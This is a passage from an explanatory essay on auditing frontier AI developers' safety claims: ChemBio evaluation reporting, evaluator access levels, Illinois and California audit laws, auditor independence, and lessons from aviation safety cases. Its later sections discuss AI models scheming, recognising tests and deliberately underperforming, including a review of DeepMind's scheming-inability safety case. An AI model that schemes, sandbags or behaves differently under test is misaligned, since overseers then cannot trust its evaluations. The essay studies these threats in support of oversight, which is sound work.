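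Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had chosen these partly because the reports were unusually detailed. Of 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully satisfied eight, and at least one partly or fully satisfied 16. Individual tests did much worse:

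- For o3, the report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 on a set of long biorisk questions.
- For Claude Opus 4, the best-reported test reached 11 of 23.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-reported tests reached 5 of 19.

None of the reports gave an example question, full elicitation details, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. The lack of an example matters most for private tests, such as the 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report. Readers could not tell whether those questions required recalling facts or planning a procedure.

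An omitted detail can reverse what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 looked no better at virology. OpenAI disclosed that models had to pick a single correct answer, but did not explain that this was easier than picking every correct answer, the method the test's makers recommended after OpenAI's report came out. When the makers ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

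The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

These scores depend on judgement. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately and resolved disagreements with a third, but only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. All three reports came out before the standard existed, so they show what developers chose to disclose without it.

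Nobody appears to have published a later scoring against STREAM, though others have graded developers in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version and did not test for chemical risk. An auditor needs the first fact to establish which version the claim covers and the second to see what the claim leaves out. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. A broad set of tests is a good sign, but each test could still have a weak warrant. Reporting has improved in at least one respect, because OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states the thresholds for its biology tests.

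A report could satisfy every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, because it covers only the quality of the reporting. It also leaves out red-teaming and laboratory trials with people. If someone adapted it to hacking, our developer could earn full marks by disclosing its crashed tool, its single network and its 5 million tokens, but its claim about small companies would still be wrong.

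### What each level of access lets an auditor check

An auditor who wants to rerun tests needs access to the model. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on public accounts of what companies had already given evaluators and on research with open models.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | What an auditor can check |
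|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off, including a version without safety training | Assertions about the results | Scoring and generalization in new runs, and inability as far as prompts and tools go |
| AL2 | Also further training on the auditor's data, and the model's word probabilities | Also a detailed description of the methods | Also inability against attackers who can train the model, and how likely rare answers are |
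| AL3 | Also the model's full internal activity, and training towards any goal | Also full reports and transcripts | Also scoring in the developer's runs, and signs of a hidden ability |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models much more capable than the last. They recommend AL3 for the largest jumps in capability, especially when the release depends on the results. Every level gives evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives more.

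The levels suit testing a model better than auditing an argument. Only AL3 includes the transcripts of the developer's own runs, so an auditor with AL1 or AL2 could have rerun the hacking exercise but would not have learned that a tool had crashed in the original. No level includes the reasoning behind the choice of risk scenarios or the decision to release. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, and an auditor of arguments may do well with AL1 access to the model and AL3 information.

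Companies have often given outside evaluators less than AL1. Those evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 had under a week, and evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave some reassurance about gross errors, but METR could not use it to check any particular inference. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full internal access on a closed model.

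Deeper access has risks for the developer. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design, and one who learns how to get past its filters could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risks of AL2 with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire. They are probably right about trade secrets, where a leak would cost the company money, but a leak about weapons could kill people outside the company.

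### When the evidence is itself dangerous

A good test question about making a biological weapon may help someone make one, and a correct answer certainly may. Results can also be hazardous, because an attacker who read that a model helps most with one stage of the work would know which model to use and what to ask it. The auditor may therefore have evidence that nobody else can see, and there are several ways to arrange this.

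| Arrangement | What the public sees | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared auditor: a vetted person reads everything in secret | The auditor's verdict | The auditor's skill and honesty, and that the developer held nothing back |
| Sealed evidence: the developer locks its files so that nobody can alter them | A date and a digital fingerprint of the files | Everything in the files, until someone opens them |
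| Published argument with withheld items | The claim, the warrants, the counts and redacted examples | That the withheld items fit their description |
| Replication by a government institute | The institute's own result | The institute's methods, and its freedom to publish bad news |

STREAM uses the third arrangement. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact an example question by hiding the pathogen and the modification but leaving the task, the four required parts of the answer and the question's difficulty relative to the others. A reader can still see that the test requires planning a procedure, which was unclear for the 33 private questions.

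Redaction works badly when readers cannot tell what the missing part supports. One entry in the contents list of an Anthropic risk report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". A developer could instead state which inference depends on the withheld material and who has checked it.

If the developer publishes the fingerprint before the test, sealing exposes any later change to the prediction or the threshold, because the fingerprint will no longer match. Sealing doesn't show that the threshold was sensible. Two newer techniques would let an auditor learn more without seeing confidential material. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments in which an auditor could run a test without reading the model's weights, and zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient before anyone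 can rely on them at scale.

Replication gives the strongest evidence about scoring, because the institute doesn't have to rely on the developer's logs. But if it uses the developer's questions, it will repeat any faults in them. The institute may also keep its methods secret, for the same good reasons as the developer, and the reader then has to trust a government instead of a company.

It seems best to base an outside audit on the published argument and have a cleared auditor or an institute check the withheld items. Readers can then look for gaps in the reasoning themselves and need to trust someone else only about the evidence. This approach will not always work for weapons, because a warrant that names the hardest step in making one is also hazardous to publish.

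In every arrangement, somebody has to trust that the developer disclosed all of its tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An auditor can look for gaps in the numbering of test runs, or ask employees privately, but can't rule out a test that nobody mentions.

### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues read the code as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also get training data, test sets and past results where the risk and the method require them. They must assess how well safeguards work, including under attack, and the code also covers the risk that testers fail to bring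 out a model's full capabilities or that the model deliberately underperforms. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match with AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They acknowledge that other readings are possible.

Illinois, through its bill SB 315, was the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. An Illinois auditor should therefore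 be able to read an appendix that the public cannot. The law also has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the audit report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, while the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require audits.

An earlier text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as "deploying" it. A developer could therefore give an auditor access before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

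California has regulated the auditors instead. A law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. In a California Assembly analysis of the 2025 version, covered audits are those that a state statute requires. If the final law uses a similar definition, it may have little effect on frontier developers until California requires them to be audited.

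Anthropic and OpenAI went further in one respect in September 2026, when they pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, though no law enforces these pledges. An embedded evaluator could notice tests that a developer runs but never reports, which are the hardest thing to check from outside. This depends on whether evaluators can choose what to look at and publish their findings without permission.

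### Following the procedure and being right

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer did what it promised. The central duty is to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The earlier text of the bill defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a change from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended.

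A process can work as intended and still produce a false claim. Suppose our developer's framework requires it to run the hacking exercise ten times, have two engineers read the logs, and release the model if every run fails. The developer did all of that, so a compliance auditor would probably pass it. But the seven-step audit defeated the claim about small companies with one leaked password. A developer might also skip a required test and still be right that its model is harmless.

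Compliance is still worth auditing because an auditor can check it against documents, at reasonable cost, without settling any open question about how to measure capabilities. An audit also catches a company that promises careful tests and doesn't run them. But people may take a passed independent audit to mean that the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed official emissions tests because the company had rigged the tests.

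A regulator could bring the two kinds of audit closer together by requiring the framework to contain a validity argument. If the developer had promised to state and back every warrant, an auditor who found no backing for the warrant about web servers would have found a breach of the framework. No auditing standard can settle whether the backing is good enough, so the auditor would still have to judge that using knowledge of hacking or virology.

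### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing the next five years' work by 30 percentage points. The report would cost the firm $3 million in expected revenue. An honest firm may publish it anyway, but a developer can also get a favourable report without anyone being dishonest, by picking a firm it expects to be lenient.

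California's law bars an auditor from conducting a covered audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Lawmakers dropped both restrictions. This makes auditors easier to find, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, but it also gives auditors who hope to join the company after the audit a reason to be lenient. The law exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and refers complaints against them to their own board. Accountants know how to check records, but they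 would need help from someone with hacking experience to identify risks such as leaked passwords.

Some evaluators have set their own rules. SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the company's report when disclosure is appropriate, so that the company cannot quote its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections to its reports. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it. This helps objectivity, but both teams still work for a company that wants to release the model.

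A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to assign auditors from a register and pay them from a fund to which every large developer contributes. Auditors would then not lose business by writing an unfavourable report. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers could reasonably object to giving their secrets to a firm that also audits their rivals. Fixed contracts of several years would be easier to introduce. The developer would still choose the auditor, but could not dismiss it for a bad report until the contract ended.

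## Whether reviewers find the faults in safety arguments

A well-paid, independent auditor can still miss a fault in an argument. Engineers in aviation, defence and other safety-critical fields have written and reviewed safety cases for decades. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether setting out an argument makes its faults easier to find, but most of it comes from accident inquiries and expert opinion, and little from experiments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins pointed out in 2020 that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective and worth the cost.

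### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 would have found the danger and prevented the loss if they had worked carefully.

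Three organisations could have caught the problem. BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case but left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was marked as both. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off without reading any of BAE's reports.

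The gap was therefore already written down, and finding it required no skill in logic. But many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists twelve common faults of military safety cases. Many of these cases were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and left out the people who flew and maintained the equipment. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. Years earlier, a witness at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An audit of compliance with a developer's AI safety framework could have the same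 weakness.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from operators, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. His review is strong evidence of how a safety case can fail, but a single accident can't show how often that happens, or how many faults other safety cases have helped people find.

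### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that the task of writing a safety case makes errors more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections, the first of which is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe may never look hard for ways it could catch fire.

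The bias may also spread to the people who check the argument. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators may adopt the mindset of those presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States don't suffer badly from the same bias. They too judge evidence from a manufacturer that wants approval.

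According to a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Leveson claims that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe when regulation relies on safety cases than when it requires specific protective measures. Another message in the same source replies that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that its author had seen no systematic bias among assessors. That impression is weak evidence, because people rarely notice their own confirmation bias. Comparing the rates of wrongful approval under each kind of regulation would be better, but this is hard because serious accidents are rare.

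Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. The alternative, detailed safety rules, also has problems. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount that a British committee in the 1970s found that such rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. Detailed rules for testing AI models would probably go out of date even faster. Leveson's objection is therefore a better reason to have someone look for faults in a safety argument than to stop writing safety arguments.

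### Fallacies in three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) studied what reviewers find when they do read a safety argument. They located eight public arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one independently and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

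| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | Nine pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | Two pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers agreed even less than the table suggests. In the first case, one faulty inference appeared 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A stopped after the first few. If that inference counts as a single fault, the reviewers found 15 faults between them and agreed on only one.

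The overlap in the third case gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. If they worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the total would be about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, which is six more than they found. The true total could be higher, since some faults are probably hard for everyone to find.

In the first case, the evidence repeatedly failed to support the claim directly above it. For example, the claim that there was enough evidence for the validity of flight crew training had four premises, but three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training. A developer makes a similar mistake if it defends a claim about novices in a laboratory by describing how carefully it wrote the exam.

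The study shows that reviewers can find faults in explicit arguments even outside their own field. It doesn't show that the explicit layout helped, because nobody reviewed the same arguments in another form. The two reviewers found the fewest faults in the case written as ordinary text and thought it the most convincing of the three, but faults in prose may also be harder to see. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad.

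They also compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for. One is arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. They make an exception if the argument cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for such evidence.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the list helped students and engineers spot fallacies. Ten years later, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues wrote in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that reviewing safety arguments was still manual and required expensive expertise.

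### Putting a number on confidence

Because reviewers disagree so much, some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Their techniques combine ratings for each piece of evidence into a figure for the final claim. Graydon and Holloway collected 12 such techniques from 15 papers. Five use Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related statements. Six track belief and uncertainty separately, and one takes a weighted average.

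For each technique, they tried to reproduce the published example and then altered it to see whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights where they could, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on their choices. They produced implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

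In one test, Graydon and Holloway applied the technique to an invented system with 21 hazards. It gave a confidence of 0.80 (on a scale from 0 to 1) that the system's makers had dealt with all of them. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, and the figure fell only to 0.77. But when they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the figure fell to 0.08. A developer could therefore raise its score by splitting well-tested hazards into smaller ones.

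Another technique gave 86% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst had 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Raising that 0.1% to 99.9% increased the result only to 90%. An AI developer using this technique could report high confidence in safety while believing it had almost certainly missed a route to harm.

Supporters of two techniques had collected some data. In an experiment on the first technique, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale, and the technique's results typically differed from their ratings by about one point or less. The students' own ratings varied about as much when they repeated them. But the researchers also used the students' ratings to set up the technique, and agreement between the two doesn't show that either the technique or the students were right. In a survey about the second technique, 13 of 21 safety experts thought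 it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody measured whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a few implausible results don't prove that a technique is usually wrong, and that it could still be better than unaided judgement. But they argue that its supporters must show by experiment that it is better. Until then, they see no justification for relying on its figures to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Their findings support Reynolds's advice not to combine an auditor's ratings into one score, but don't affect a confidence limit on a model's success rate, because that limit comes from counting attempts.

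### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Another response to confirmation bias is to write doubts into the argument as defeaters, as Goemans and colleagues do in their cyber template. A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the hacking exercise, one defeater is that the model might use a leaked password. The developer can refute it with evidence or narrow the claim to exclude it. Otherwise, the developer must record a residual doubt, estimate the risk, and get someone with authority to accept it.

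Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby gave defeaters a central role in Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers check each step for missing warrants and ask whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They can also write counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

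Many inability claims may not be able to meet this standard, since it is nearly always credible that a better prompt or tool would reveal the ability. For example, the AI safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves some defeaters open. BAE had listed H73 as open too, and listing an open defeater helps only if somebody has to deal with it before deployment.

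### An outside review of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's researchers had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness, or understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Based on their tests, they concluded that the model did not have both. Six reviewers each worked on the case about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total.

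The reviewers found important gaps. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

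The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth, which is enough to refute the premise as worded. The reviewers' other main example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses.

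It is less clear how much the method contributed. Before the structured review, each reviewer read the safety case and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes included many of the later findings, and reviewers with more relevant experience identified more of the problems. The structured review never developed a few of these early doubts, such as the point that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. However, the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have influenced even their first reading.

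The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in an AI safety case, but weak evidence that Assurance 2.0 helped them do it. No other team reviewed the same safety case without the method, and Bloomfield, who helped create the method, also helped write the paper.

### Paying people to refute the argument

Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues followed this advice. A regulator could go further and pay a separate team for each serious fault the team finds. QinetiQ's failure shows that independence alone does not make reviewers read the reports. A team paid for each fault would have a reason to read them, but also a reason to exaggerate, so someone else would have to decide which faults count.

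Taylor and colleagues' contest comes closest to testing this idea, although its team examined AI models rather than arguments. The team misjudged most of the models, and the researchers could measure those mistakes only because they knew which models were hiding an ability.

Researchers could test reviewers in the same way by planting known faults in a safety case. They would randomly assign reviewers to read it as ordinary prose, as a structured argument, or as a structured argument with defeaters. They would count how many planted faults each group found and how many sound steps it wrongly rejected. If 40% of the prose readers and 60% of the structured-argument readers would spot a given fault, the trial would need about 100 reviewers in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several faults would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Nobody appears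 to have published a controlled trial of this kind on AI safety cases, whether to test defeaters, paid refuters or Assurance 2.0.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

The people who checked the Nimrod had advantages that reviewers of AI models lack. They could inspect the aircraft and see that fuel might reach a hot duct, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it could attack a company. A model may also recognise a test and respond to it, which a duct cannot do. Barrett and colleagues could point out that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, but they could not tell from reading alone whether it had happened.

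There is also less time to review AI safety cases. BAE and the project team took about four years over the safety case for the Nimrod, an aircraft whose design was decades old. DeepMind's safety case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review would take up most of that period even if it began on the first day. Reviewers may have to start with faults they can find by reading, such as undefined terms and missing premises. Barrett and colleagues note that if they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early on such grounds and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

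The lessons about people and organisations apply more directly, because they don't depend on the technology. An AI company's managers can also sign a report without reading it, or assume that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster. A regulator could make this harder by requiring everyone who approves a safety case to name the most serious unresolved defeater and explain why they accept the risk.
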